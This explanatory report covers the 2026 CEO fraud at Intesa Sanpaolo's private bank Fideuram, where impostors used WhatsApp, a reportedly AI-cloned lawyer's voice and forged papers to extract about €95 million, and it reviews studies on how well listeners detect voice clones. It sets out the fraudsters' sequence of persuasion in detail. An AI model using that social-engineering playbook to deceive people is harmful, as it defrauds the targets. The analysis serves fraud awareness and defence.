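# The €95 million voice-clone and WhatsApp fraud at Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private bank

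## What happened at Fideuram in February 2026?

In February 2026 fraudsters tricked Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, into having about €95 million ($108 million) sent to accounts abroad, mainly in China and Hong Kong. They messaged him on WhatsApp, posing as Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Fideuram's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. They then phoned him in the voice of a lawyer he knew, which they had reportedly cloned with AI. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and recovered more than half of the money with help from banks and authorities in several countries. About €36 million was still missing in late September, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

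The main press accounts date the deception to February without giving a day. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), Molesini resigned as chairman on 12 March for what the official statement described as personal reasons. Milan prosecutors, working with magistrates in Lisbon, traced €13 million to a Portuguese bank, and a judge ordered the money seized. The fraud became public only on 25 September, when Corriere della Sera ran the story in its print edition. Reuters and several Italian outlets followed the same day.

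### Fideuram and its parent

Fideuram, in full Fideuram – Intesa Sanpaolo Private Banking, manages the savings and investments of well-off people. It reaches them mostly through financial advisers, about 5,900 across its three networks, according to Intesa Sanpaolo's *Half-yearly report as at 30 June 2026* (2026). Intesa controls Fideuram and places it in its Private Banking Division, which also includes a private bank in Luxembourg, the Swiss bank Reyl, which Fideuram owns outright, and other companies. Fideuram also belongs to a larger wealth-management business that is led by Tommaso Corcos and includes the fund manager Eurizon, according to an April announcement by Intesa Sanpaolo (2026).

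Fideuram's parent, Intesa, is far larger and is Italy's biggest lender, with total assets of about €993 billion and nearly 90,000 employees at the end of June 2026. Its size explains why the headlines focused on the parent. Reuters wrote that the scam had cost "Italy's top bank" millions, and four days later *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) put the cost at nearly €100 million.

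The headlines mislead about the fraud, because the fraudsters deceived Fideuram's chairman and Fideuram made the payments. Reuters and il Giornale report no deception of anyone at the parent company and no intrusion into its systems, though the fraudsters used the name of Intesa's chief executive. The figure of nearly €100 million is also the total paid out, before any of the money came back. In accounting terms the headlines are fair, because Intesa's consolidated accounts include the results of the companies it controls, so a loss at Fideuram is also a loss to the group.

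### Clients' money and the bank's own

Italian reports often set the €95 million beside the roughly €450 billion that Fideuram is said to manage, a figure given by both il Giornale and Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). It probably comes from the €452.3 billion that the group's private-banking division administered at mid-year, which Marciano (2026) reported in August in *Intesa Sanpaolo, Fideuram*. Intesa's own half-yearly report gives a lower total for the division, €396.2 billion under management and administration. The two totals evidently count different things, and adding the €45.9 billion of clients' deposits listed in Intesa's report would close most of the gap. Both totals cover the whole division, not just Fideuram itself.

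Nearly all of that wealth consists of clients' funds, shares, bonds, insurance policies and similar assets, which the bank invests or looks after for them. The €95 million reportedly came instead from Fideuram's treasury, the department that manages the bank's own cash and payments. *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (Forbes Italia, 2026) reports that the fraudsters asked for the treasury specifically. *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram* (Avico, 2026), citing Corriere, also says the money was the bank's own. If so, the loss falls on Fideuram and, through it, on Intesa, and clients' portfolios were not involved.

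This affects how large the request would have looked. Il Post argues that a sum close to €100 million was normal for the kind of deal the fraudsters described, and that a bank managing €450 billion could easily afford it. The second point is weak because a bank cannot spend its clients' investments on a deal for its parent. Profit is a better measure. The Private Banking Division earned €840 million after tax in the first six months of 2026, so €95 million equals about three weeks of its profit, and the missing €36 million about eight days. A bank of this size can absorb such a loss, but it is still a lot of money to send abroad on the basis of a few messages and a phone call.

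### The people

Molesini had spent many years in finance. According to FIRSTonline's *Paolo Molesini appointed chairman of Intesa San Paolo Private Banking*, he is a Venetian with a business degree from Ca' Foscari and an MBA from INSEAD, who began at the consumer-goods group Henkel and moved into financial services in London in 1986. He was Fideuram's chief executive and general manager from 2015 to 2020 and became its chairman in February 2020. In 2024 Intesa Sanpaolo renewed the management of its wealth-management companies, confirmed him in the chair and appointed Lino Mainolfi as Fideuram's chief executive and general manager. (Italian companies call their chairman *presidente*, which is why some English texts describe Molesini as Fideuram's president.)

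He was therefore not running the bank when the WhatsApp message arrived. A chief executive normally manages a company day to day, directing its departments, deciding on transactions within limits set by the board, and answering to the board for the results. A chairman leads the board, which involves calling its meetings, setting the agenda, making sure directors get the information they need, and overseeing the management without doing its work. Intesa divides the roles the same way at the top of the group, where Gian Maria Gros-Pietro is chair and Messina is managing director and chief executive.

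Under this division of labour, an order to move the bank's cash would ordinarily come from the chief executive or from managers under him. In the published accounts, it went from the chairman to the finance director, and neither Reuters nor il Giornale mentions Mainolfi. The press reports do not make clear whether Fideuram's rules gave its chairman any authority over payments. Molesini's history may have made the instruction more likely to be followed, since anyone who had worked at the bank before 2020 had taken orders from him as chief executive. This is a guess based on the dates, and no report makes the point.

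The fraudsters first used the name of Messina, who had written nothing himself. Forbes Italia describes his as a name that nobody at Piazza San Carlo, Intesa's headquarters in Turin, would question, which partly explains why they chose it.

The lawyer was Paolo Nastasi, managing partner in Italy of A&O Shearman, a large international law firm. Il Giornale and Il Post name him, while Reuters refers only to a senior partner at a prominent law firm. Molesini knew him personally. Nastasi had nothing to do with the fraud and, according to il Giornale, knew nothing about it.

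The finance director remains unnamed. Il Giornale reports that this person carried out the transfers on the chairman's instructions, while Reuters reports, less specifically, that Molesini instructed "his finance department". Neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, according to Reuters' sources.

### Terms

Il Post classes the case as a typical *CEO fraud*, in which criminals pose as a senior executive, or someone acting for one, to get an employee or colleague to send money. The target is usually described as an employee who receives an order from above. Molesini fit this pattern even though he chaired the bank's board, because Messina ranked above him in the group.

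Official statistics use a wider category, *business email compromise*, for payment frauds that rely on forged or hijacked business messages. Although the name mentions only email, the fraud at Fideuram also used WhatsApp and the telephone. The emails came last and gave the details of the companies and accounts that were to receive the money.

Both kinds of fraud depend on *social engineering*, which means deceiving people into doing what an attacker wants, without breaking into a computer system. Il Giornale opens its account by saying that nobody had needed to break into any IT system.

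*Spoofing* is falsifying the apparent sender of a message or call. In the Fideuram fraud, the criminals spoofed their emails to look as though they came from Nastasi's firm.

*Voice cloning* means using a model and recordings of a particular person to produce speech that sounds like them. Il Post notes that recordings of people with a public profile are easy to find online, in interviews, conference talks and company videos.

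A *deepfake* is audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A cloned voice on the telephone is an audio deepfake. Reuters, Il Post and il Giornale mention no faked video in the Fideuram case.

### The public record

Almost all public information about the case comes from press reports, which are based on unnamed sources and material from the criminal investigation. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment to Reuters.

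Much of the Italian coverage repeats a single account. Il Giornale, Il Post and Avico all credit Corriere della Sera with the reconstruction, so their agreement on details such as the treasury or the lawyer's voice is not independent confirmation. Italian journalists use the conditional mood for claims they report second-hand, and Il Post uses it for the WhatsApp message, the telephone call and the voice cloning. English retellings tend to state the same claims as fact.

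Reuters credits Corriere with breaking the story but relies on two people "familiar with the matter", who confirmed the sum, the impersonation of Messina, the use of AI to copy the lawyer's voice and the main destinations of the money. Reuters does not identify them, so it is unclear whether they also spoke to Corriere. Only one of the two told Reuters that prosecutors were investigating a foreign national living outside Europe.

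The reporting is more specific about the legal case. Il Giornale names the two Milan prosecutors, Alfonso Serritiello and Barbara Benzi; the lawyer who filed the complaint, Guido Alleva; and the judge who ordered the seizure of the money in Portugal, Sonia Mancini. Such details normally come from court papers, and anyone with access to the file can check them. They mostly concern the pursuit of the money. The deception is harder to document, especially the phone call, because Molesini is the only person reported to have heard the voice. Investigators and newspapers presumably know how it sounded only from him. Reuters, Il Post and il Giornale mention neither a recording of the call nor a technical analysis of one.

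Secondhand coverage states as fact some claims that the evidence does not support. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message*, which links to Reuters, opens by saying that an executive "lost his high-paying position" because of the scam, and also says that no humans were behind the call. Reuters had reported that the executive resigned for personal reasons and that the callers used AI to imitate a voice.

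## How did the fraudsters persuade the chairman to order the transfers?

The fraudsters gave Molesini an order that appeared to come from a superior, then supplied the confirmations a careful banker might look for. He received a WhatsApp message in Messina's name, then a call in the voice of a lawyer he knew, then emails with legal papers and account details. Each new contact settled a doubt that the previous one had left open. No published account mentions Molesini obtaining any confirmation himself.

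*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the sequence and attributes it to the Milan court's decree of preventive seizure, an order that freezes suspected proceeds of crime before any trial. The decree took effect in May, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e voce replicata con Ia* (2026). The suspected offences are aggravated fraud and impersonation, according to Zazoom's *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all’ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026), which reproduces the opening of an article from the news site Open. Such a decree rests on what investigators have gathered so far, and no trial has tested its version of events.

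Williams's article also needs some caution. It appeared on a general-interest website, The Vermilion, and reads like a translation from Italian. It calls one impostor "the false Ad", apparently because *ad* is the Italian abbreviation for *amministratore delegato*, or chief executive. But its figure for the total paid out, €95.18 million, is consistent with La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*. Subtracting the €42.565 million that came back from Hong Kong and the €13.1 million blocked in Portugal leaves about €39.5 million, which is the loss La Stampa gives, although the first reports put it at €36 million. Only Williams reports some details of the deception, including the unfamiliar phone number and the forged power of attorney, and the arithmetic cannot confirm those.

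### The WhatsApp message

Williams says the message reached Molesini on Monday 23 February. The sender posed as Messina and wanted urgent transfers so that Intesa would not miss a deal abroad. Williams describes the deal as the purchase of an international bank, while the reports that rely on Corriere mention only a foreign financial operation.

Corriere's second article, excerpted in Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026), describes Molesini as believing that he was carrying out Messina's instructions. If so, he had little reason to judge the purchase on its merits, as he would have judged a proposal from a stranger or a subordinate, because he thought the head of the group had already approved it and that his own part was to get the money out in time.

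The accounts differ on how the fraudsters explained why a parent bank as large as Intesa needed its subsidiary's cash. Il Giornale refers to technical reasons and Avico to practical ones, while Il Post reports that the fake Messina hinted at technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly. In Williams's version, the fraudsters said the payments had to go through Fideuram because a leak would wreck the deal.

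The fraudsters may have used both explanations, but secrecy would have protected them better. Intesa makes payments all day, so a technical problem there would have invited someone to ask its treasury when it would be fixed. Secrecy ruled that out, because the supposed deal depended on nobody asking around. Only Williams reports the demand for secrecy, but it is believable because calls for confidentiality are common in payment frauds. Regione Piemonte, the regional government in Turin, includes them in its public list of warning signs.

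Nobody has explained publicly how the fraudsters faked the WhatsApp account. They could have taken over Messina's own account or opened a new one in his name. According to Williams, the message came from a different number from the one Molesini had for Messina, which suggests a new account. Il Giornale's statement that nobody had to break into an IT system is also consistent with this. WhatsApp lets people choose the name and picture that others see, so setting up an account in someone else's name requires no technical skill.

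Williams writes that the sender's familiar tone and references convinced Molesini despite the number. None of the reports prints the messages, so readers can't tell how good the imitation was or whether the false Messina gave a reason for writing from a new phone.

### The lawyer

A text message, even from the right person, did not prove that the deal was real. Companies hire outside lawyers when they buy other companies, so a banker would expect a call from one next. The caller introduced himself as Paolo Nastasi and, according to Il Post, offered to act as intermediary in the deal. Molesini knew Nastasi and took the voice, reportedly a clone, for his. He now seemed to have heard about the deal from a second person, who did not work for Intesa.

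Il Post, il Giornale and Sky TG24, all following Corriere, say the cloned voice was the lawyer's, as did the two people who spoke to Reuters. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Voce falsa dell'AD di Intesa con l'IA* (2026) reports that it was the voice of Intesa's chief executive, but this probably confuses the two impersonations. Williams writes that an impostor "contacts" Molesini in Nastasi's name, and it is unclear whether he did so by telephone.

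### The papers

Williams reports that the false lawyer then asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent him a power of attorney that Intesa's top managers appeared to have signed. Eleven payment instructions followed on the law firm's letterhead. These are presumably the emails that il Giornale and Il Post describe.

A confidentiality agreement makes discretion a legal duty, so a chairman who took it seriously would have felt bound not to mention the deal even to close colleagues. The forged power of attorney, a document in which one party authorises another to act for it, appeared to show that the lawyer could speak for Intesa. It also made an order sent by text message look like a formal corporate decision. The payment instructions specified where to send the money and gave Fideuram's finance staff the kind of document they were used to handling.

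A French-language article, *Des escrocs ont utilisé un deepfake vocal généré par IA*, reports that the fraudsters supported their request with 11 forged documents. This matches both Williams's 11 payment instructions and the number of transfers, so the documents were most likely the instructions, one for each payment. Counting the power of attorney, the fraudsters would then have forged at least 12 documents.

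As with the WhatsApp account, the reports do not explain how the fraudsters disguised the emails. They could have falsified the sender's address or used one that looked like the real one.

### The order to the treasury

Molesini could not send the money himself. Il Post and il Giornale report nothing between the emails and his instruction to the finance director, who carried it out. This leaves unclear why a finance director would move €95 million on a chairman's instruction alone.

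According to Williams, Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, presumably the same person, had also received a WhatsApp message. Its sender posed as "the CEO of the company" and told him that Molesini would contact him to arrange urgent and confidential transfers, so he was expecting Molesini's request when it came.

Williams does not make clear which chief executive the fraudsters impersonated. If it was Lino Mainolfi, who ran Fideuram, the head of treasury would have thought his own superior had approved the payments. If it was Messina, the approval would have seemed to come from the top of the group. Either way, he had more than the chairman's word to rely on. Neither Reuters nor il Giornale mentions this second message, so Williams is the only source for it, but it would explain why the head of treasury carried out the chairman's order, which the other reports leave unclear.

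It would also mean that the fraudsters knew a good deal about Fideuram. The names and posts of senior managers are public, but their mobile numbers usually are not, and neither is the fact that Molesini knew Nastasi personally. None of the accounts explains how the fraudsters got this information.

### Eleven transfers

Forbes Italia reports that the €95 million left within a few hours, but La Stampa dates the fraud to 23–25 February. Williams lists one transfer of €4.98 million on the Monday, six on the Tuesday, and four totalling €42.565 million on the Wednesday. That leaves about €47.6 million for Tuesday's six.

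The three-day version is more convincing because two outlets report it, with dates and amounts that add up. Forbes Italia published its article on the morning the story broke, a day before La Stampa's dates appeared. Williams puts Molesini's first message and the first transfer on the same day, so "a few hours" may be roughly right for the first payment. The call, the papers and the order to the treasury would all have had to happen between that message and the transfer.

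Urgency can explain Monday's payment, but the transfers continued on Tuesday and Wednesday. Molesini and the head of treasury had two nights to reflect and several chances to mention the deal to someone. The fraudsters therefore also needed both men to stay quiet, and the demand for secrecy would have ensured that.

The payments also grew, from just under €5 million on Monday to an average of about €7.9 million on Tuesday and about €10.6 million on Wednesday. Whether or not the fraudsters planned it, a first transfer that goes through without complaint makes the next one look routine. By Tuesday, stopping would also have meant admitting that Monday's payment might have been a mistake.

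### The warning signs

Banks and public bodies in Italy warn people about much of what Molesini saw. Regione Piemonte lists as warning signs urgent requests, calls for confidentiality and payments outside the usual procedure. A guide from the bank workers' union FABI (2025) tells readers to check the sender's number for discrepancies and says that a message in urgent language is a scam. Intesa Sanpaolo's own leaflet, *La truffa dei fondi da salvare*, tells customers to distrust unknown phone numbers and urgent requests, and to hang up and contact the bank directly.

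If Williams is right, the approach to Molesini showed all of these signs. But urgency and secrecy, which are strong evidence of fraud for an ordinary saver, are weaker evidence for a senior banker. A warning sign is only useful if it turns up much more often in frauds than in honest requests. Ordinary savers almost never get an honest request to move their money today and tell nobody, but senior bankers do, because buyers of companies work to deadlines and keep their plans quiet so that news of a takeover doesn't move share prices. A chairman who followed FABI's rule on urgent language would turn away real business.

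The amount was also plausible, as Il Post considers €95 million normal for the kind of deal described. The fraudsters had chosen a story in which everything they needed from Molesini looked like ordinary deal-making. Others had used a similar story before. Blitz quotidiano reports that a manager at the television producer Fremantle received a WhatsApp message in his chairman's name asking for nearly €1 million to buy a foreign company.

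This defence does not cover every warning sign. Messina would normally have written from the number Molesini already had, so a strange number was good evidence that something was wrong. It was also odd for the head of a group with a large treasury of its own to ask for a subsidiary's cash by WhatsApp. These two facts should have counted for much more than the urgency, but a voice Molesini recognised and official-looking papers seem to have outweighed them.

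### One source behind every confirmation

Molesini had heard about the deal by WhatsApp, telephone and email, and the three accounts agreed. The same people were behind all three, but they looked like separate confirmations from Intesa's chief executive and an outside law firm. The central mistake was to treat each channel as a separate confirmation without checking whether the sources were independent.

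Suppose a man at the door claims to be from the gas company. When the householder asks for proof, he hands over a card with a telephone number, and the woman who answers vouches for him. The householder has learned almost nothing from the call, because a burglar would have printed an accomplice's number on the card. The householder could have tested the man's claim by calling the number on an old gas bill instead.

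As an invented example, suppose a chairman receives 200 requests like the one Molesini got, 100 genuine and 100 fraudulent. A lawyer phones to confirm 95 of the genuine requests, and well-organised fraudsters arrange a similar call for 90 of theirs. The chairman therefore gets 185 calls, of which 95, or 51%, concern genuine requests. The chance that a request was genuine was already 50% before the call, so the call barely raises it. If emails then follow in the same proportions, the chance rises to about 53%.

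Now suppose that the chairman rings the lawyer himself, on a number he already has. The real lawyer confirms 95 of the genuine requests and, through a misunderstanding, one of the fraudulent ones. Of the 96 confirmed requests, 95 are genuine, or about 99%. The lawyer's words may be the same in both situations, but the chairman is less likely to hear them in this one if the request is false.

Statisticians measure this with the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The lawyer's incoming call has a ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, or about 1.06. The chairman's own call has a ratio of 0.95 to 0.01, or 95. Ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so someone who mistakes the incoming call and the emails for two independent checks as strong as the chairman's own call will multiply 95 by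 95 and put the odds at about 9,000 to 1 in favour of the deal, when the evidence supports odds only slightly better than even.

In fairness to Molesini, recognising a voice used to be good evidence, because few criminals could imitate a particular lawyer well enough to deceive someone who knew him. If only two of the 100 fraudulent requests came with a convincing imitation, a request made in a familiar voice would be 98% likely to be genuine. Voice cloning weakens this evidence by making convincing imitations more common, but a listener who hasn't taken that into account will go on trusting voices as before. Headed paper is different, since forgers could copy it long before AI.

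The message, call and emails were probably more convincing because they fit together. Avico describes the call as consistent with the message, and the emails supplied the accounts that the supposed deal needed. Matching stories are good evidence when they come from independent sources, but a single group of fraudsters can easily keep its own story consistent.

If Williams is right about the message to the head of treasury, it extended the same trick to two honest people. The head of treasury heard from the real chairman, whom he knew, and the request matched what the WhatsApp message had led him to expect. Molesini would have found that his colleague already knew about the secret deal. Each could take the other's knowledge as proof that the deal was real, though both had learned of it from the fraudsters. If either had asked how the other knew, the answer would have led back to a WhatsApp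 message.

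## Can a cloned voice fool someone who knows the speaker?

A cloned voice can probably fool someone who knows the speaker, though not every time. In two large experiments, listeners who mostly did not know the speakers accepted a clone as the same person in 59% of cases in one and about 80% in the other. Few researchers have tested people who do know the speaker, and their results conflict, but familiarity doesn't seem to protect a listener reliably. Molesini's mistake is therefore easy to believe, but public evidence on whether AI produced the voice he heard is limited.

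### How voice cloning works

People recognise a voice partly by its pitch and tone, which depend on the speaker's throat and mouth, and partly by habits such as accent and pace. A cloning system has to separate these features from the words. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the usual method. A neural network called an *encoder* turns a recording into a list of numbers describing the voice. A second network, the *decoder*, then produces new speech that fits the description.

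Engineers can train an encoder on recordings of many people, adjusting it until two recordings of one person give similar lists and recordings of different people give different ones. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, tested six encoders of this kind, built for recognising speakers, which describe a voice in 192 to 512 numbers. Software compares two voices by treating each list as an arrow and measuring the angle between the arrows, usually with the *cosine similarity*:

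cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. If each voice needed only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. A good clone scores close to 1 against the real speaker.

Because the description consists of numbers, software can also blend two people's voices. Tang and Groh mixed clones of two speakers in different proportions and asked listeners whether the result was the first speaker. The proportion of "same" answers rose with the first speaker's share of the mixture, from about 24% at a tenth or less to 37% when the shares were about equal and 55% for the first speaker's clone alone.

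The system can produce speech in two ways. In *text-to-speech*, an operator types a sentence, and the model works out how to pronounce it and generates it in the target's voice. In *voice conversion*, an impostor speaks, and the model keeps the words and much of the timing but replaces the impostor's voice with the target's. Many systems first calculate how strong each frequency should be at each moment, and a final component turns these values into a sound wave.

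Current systems need little audio. Tang and Groh made each clone from a single recording, about 12 seconds long on average. A team described in the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* used about a minute per speaker. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, collected far more, at least an hour of speech from each of four newsreaders. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* cites an experiment in which three seconds gave an 85% match to the original, but a match score doesn't measure whether a clone would convince a friend. One interview or conference talk would provide enough audio to clone the voice of a lawyer who speaks in public.

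### Live calls and telephone lines

A recorded message is easier to fake than a live conversation because the faker can make several versions and throw away the bad ones, which a caller can't do. Researchers also choose among versions. For *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) generated at least three versions of each clone, and at least three people had to agree on which one to use.

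With text-to-speech, the caller also has to type each answer while the other person waits. Prepared sentences help only if the conversation goes as planned. Voice conversion removes the typing, but the model has to convert each fragment of speech before the speaker finishes the sentence. Longer fragments give the model more context but lengthen the delay. The impostor still has to supply the right words and manner, and know how the lawyer would talk to this particular banker.

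The call to Molesini was reportedly live, but press accounts do not include its length or whether he asked any questions. A caller who did most of the talking and hung up after two minutes would have avoided most of these difficulties.

Cloned voices seem easier to detect when the speech is longer and less scripted. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played extra clips to 30 listeners and asked them which voices were real. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two. López-Jareño and colleagues found a similar difference in Spanish, where listeners spotted 71% of cloned interview clips but only 51% of cloned audiobook clips. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions.

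This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is provisional. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and Barrington and colleagues could not separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech in their small follow-up. In both experiments, a text-to-speech model generated the clones from transcripts of spontaneous talk. An impostor using voice conversion would hesitate, laugh and interrupt naturally, because a person would be speaking.

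A cloned voice is also harder to detect over the phone. A traditional line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, while a good recording goes several times higher, so the line removes some of the sound in which a flaw might be audible. Compression and poor reception distort the rest. Listeners can also blame the connection for anything odd, since a metallic echo that would be suspicious in a studio recording is normal on a mobile phone.

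Gohsen and colleagues sorted the clues that listeners report using into four groups: stray noises and other artefacts, inflection, pronunciation, and rhythm. A bad phone line mostly obscures the first group. This may not matter much, because listeners in the Barrington experiments mentioned background noise 79 times, but its average level had no significant effect on how well they did. Pace and melody come through much better on a phone call. Most of the experiments below used clean recordings, so people would probably do worse on the telephone than these results suggest.

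### Does it sound human?

The fraudsters needed a voice that sounded both human and like the person they were impersonating. A cloned voice can have either quality without the other, and researchers usually study the two separately.

Barrington and colleagues used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers. They then played single clips to 300 listeners, who had to say whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners did not know that half the clips were real. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

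In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. The researchers ran three experiments with 50 British listeners each, using clones made from about four minutes of speech per person. In the first experiment with clones, listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In the second, which added generic AI voices not modelled on anyone, they judged 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices to be human.

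The gap between the two figures matters more than either figure alone, because some listeners answer "human" more often than others. Researchers correct for this with a measure called *d-prime*, which is zero when a listener cannot tell two kinds of voice apart. For cloned voices, it was 0.10 in the first of these experiments and 0.13 in the second. For generic AI voices, it was 1.30 in one experiment and 2.93 in another, so listeners could recognise a synthetic voice when it did not copy a real person.

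Barrington's listeners, by contrast, called 67% of real voices human but only 39% of clones. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all their clips, including the real ones, and chose recordings without stumbles. This removed clues that might have helped listeners recognise a clone or a real speaker. A fraudster can clean up a cloned voicemail before sending it, but has less control over a live call.

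Work from 2026 has not settled how well people do:

- Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that listeners classified real and AI voices significantly better than chance.
- *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports the opposite for scam calls. Twenty-two people judged 16 clips each and were right 37.5% of the time. The nine or so who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes still got 9.6 of the 16 wrong on average.
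- Gohsen and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier studies and found that many put accuracy between 60% and 80%, with some results well below 50%.

With only 16 clips, a few convincing clones and a few stiff human readers can pull the average below half, so a score of 37.5% doesn't mean that people are generally worse than chance at recognising AI. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reaches a more secure conclusion, that listeners can't reliably detect AI voices unaided in realistic conditions.

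Listeners who have reason to doubt every voice also reject more real ones. When Lavan and colleagues mixed recordings of real voices with generic AI voices, listeners judged 81% of the real ones to be human. When they mixed the same recordings with clones, the figure fell to 62%. A banker who hung up on every caller who sounded slightly odd would cut off many genuine callers.

Barrington and colleagues expected people to do worse outside the laboratory, where they are more distracted. Gohsen and colleagues tested this with 30 participants, who listened to newsreaders and their clones while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally reduce their accuracy, and showing them related news footage instead improved it. Light distraction may therefore matter less than expected. But handling a €95 million deal with a deadline is more demanding than the memory task, and the participants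 were not under pressure from someone they believed to be a chief executive.

### Does it sound like this person?

Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to another 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs with two real clips of one speaker, 83% of pairs with a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, and 11% of pairs with two different people who sounded similar. Listeners therefore usually mistook the clone for the real speaker, even though they could usually tell similar voices apart.

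Tang and Groh ran a much larger test, with 1,290 listeners and nearly 125,000 answers about 100 American public figures. The clones did less well in it:

- Two real recordings of the same speaker: 69% "same".
- A real recording and a clone of that speaker: 59%.
- Real recordings of two speakers of similar age, the same sex and the same broad accent group: 26%.

In both experiments, a clone came most of the way from sounding like a different person to sounding like the real one (81% in the first and 77% in the second). The main difference is that Tang and Groh's listeners often failed to recognize that two real clips were of the same person. The clips they heard came from different interviews and podcasts, with different microphones and moods. When both clips came from the same recording, listeners answered "same" 91% of the time. Barrington's volunteers recorded themselves answering a series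 of prompts, which probably made their clips more alike.

A person's voice varies from day to day, so listeners have to allow for some difference, which helps a clone pass as the real speaker. Nastasi would have sounded slightly different on a mobile phone than in person, and Molesini had no reason to expect an exact match.

These figures also show that a familiar-sounding voice helps rule out another person but does almost nothing to rule out a clone. On Barrington's figures, a match is about 9 times as likely when both voices belong to the same person as when they belong to different people with similar voices (100 to 11). It is only 1.2 times as likely when the alternative is a clone (100 to 83). Tang and Groh's figures give likelihood ratios of 2.7 and 1.2.

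Cloned voices may fool recognition software more easily than they fool people. Tang and Groh found that when software scored two voices as highly similar, listeners judged synthetic voices to be the same speaker less often than the results for real voices would predict. The clones had many of the features the software measured but lacked something people noticed.

### Listeners who know the speaker

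Most of these listeners were comparing the voices of strangers, or at best celebrities. A friend should do better because he remembers how the speaker sounds in many moods and situations. Lavan and colleagues cite research in which people recognised partners and friends very reliably, and warn that a clone good enough to fool strangers may not convince someone who knows the voice well. They add that listeners are prone to error when they know the speaker only slightly. Molesini knew Nastasi personally, but the reports do not specify how well he knew him or how recently they had spoken.

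An early test supported the idea that knowing a voice helps people detect a clone of it. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), researchers made clones from 30 seconds of speech and asked participants whether each clip came from the original speaker. For famous people, whose voices the participants generally knew, only 20% of answers were yes. But the cloning system was crude by today's standards, and someone who knew the voice could have noticed faults that newer systems no longer produce.

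López-Jareño and colleagues tested a newer system and found that knowing the speaker gave hardly any benefit. Their 28 Spanish listeners heard real and cloned interviews with ten Spanish celebrities and said whether they knew each voice. They correctly told real from cloned speech 76.7% of the time for voices they knew and 73.9% for voices they did not, a difference that was not significant. With so few listeners and speakers, the test could have missed a modest benefit but would probably have detected a large one. The listeners also knew these voices as those of celebrities, which is different from knowing a lawyer's voice from meetings.

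The closest published parallel to the Fideuram call may be an online experiment by Barnekow and colleagues, which Gohsen and colleagues summarise. Barnekow's team cloned a university professor's voice and played it to people who knew the professor. Only 37% of answers correctly identified the voice as fake, even though participants knew they were taking part in a test. The other 63% included "no idea" answers as well as mistakes.

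A familiar voice can also help the impostor. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), researchers gave a virtual character the cloned voice of someone the participants knew. Participants often recognised the speaker and then formed expectations about how the character should look and behave. According to the study, recognition can be high even when people detect AI only slightly better than chance. A listener can therefore identify whose voice it is without realising that it is a clone.

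People who know the speaker may notice something slightly wrong with a cloned voice. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated clones and recordings of themselves and their friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The friends rated the clones the same as or lower than the recordings for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while the strangers tended to rate the clones higher. The researchers suggest that cloning systems smooth out individual accents and mannerisms. Strangers may like the smoother voice, but a friend may miss the lost features. However, the participants were rating their impressions, and a voice that sounds a little less trustworthy than usual can still be convincing.

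None of these experiments used Italian. The closest language tested was Spanish, and López-Jareño's listeners did better in Spanish (66%) than in Japanese (55%), which hardly any of them understood. If the call was in Italian, as seems likely, Molesini had the advantage of hearing his own language. Results from English may also not carry over, because cloning systems may handle Italian better or worse.

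Most of these listeners also had an advantage over Molesini, because they knew that some of the voices were fake. López-Jareño and colleagues think that listeners would miss more fakes outside the laboratory for this reason. Molesini was expecting business about a secret deal, and the caller gave a name, so he only had to notice if the voice was wrong rather than pick it out of many.

Averages also understate what a fraudster can do. Lavan and colleagues found that some clones sounded much less real than the person they copied, and others more real. A fraudster who could choose which of several lawyers to impersonate could test a clone of each and use the best. Fraud that fails rarely makes the news, so one success is weak evidence of how often such calls work.

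### Was the voice at Fideuram a clone?

The public evidence for cloning is Corriere's reconstruction and the accounts of the two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Their accounts strengthen the evidence somewhat, but Reuters does not report how they knew. They could have seen a technical analysis, read Molesini's statement or heard the story from a colleague.

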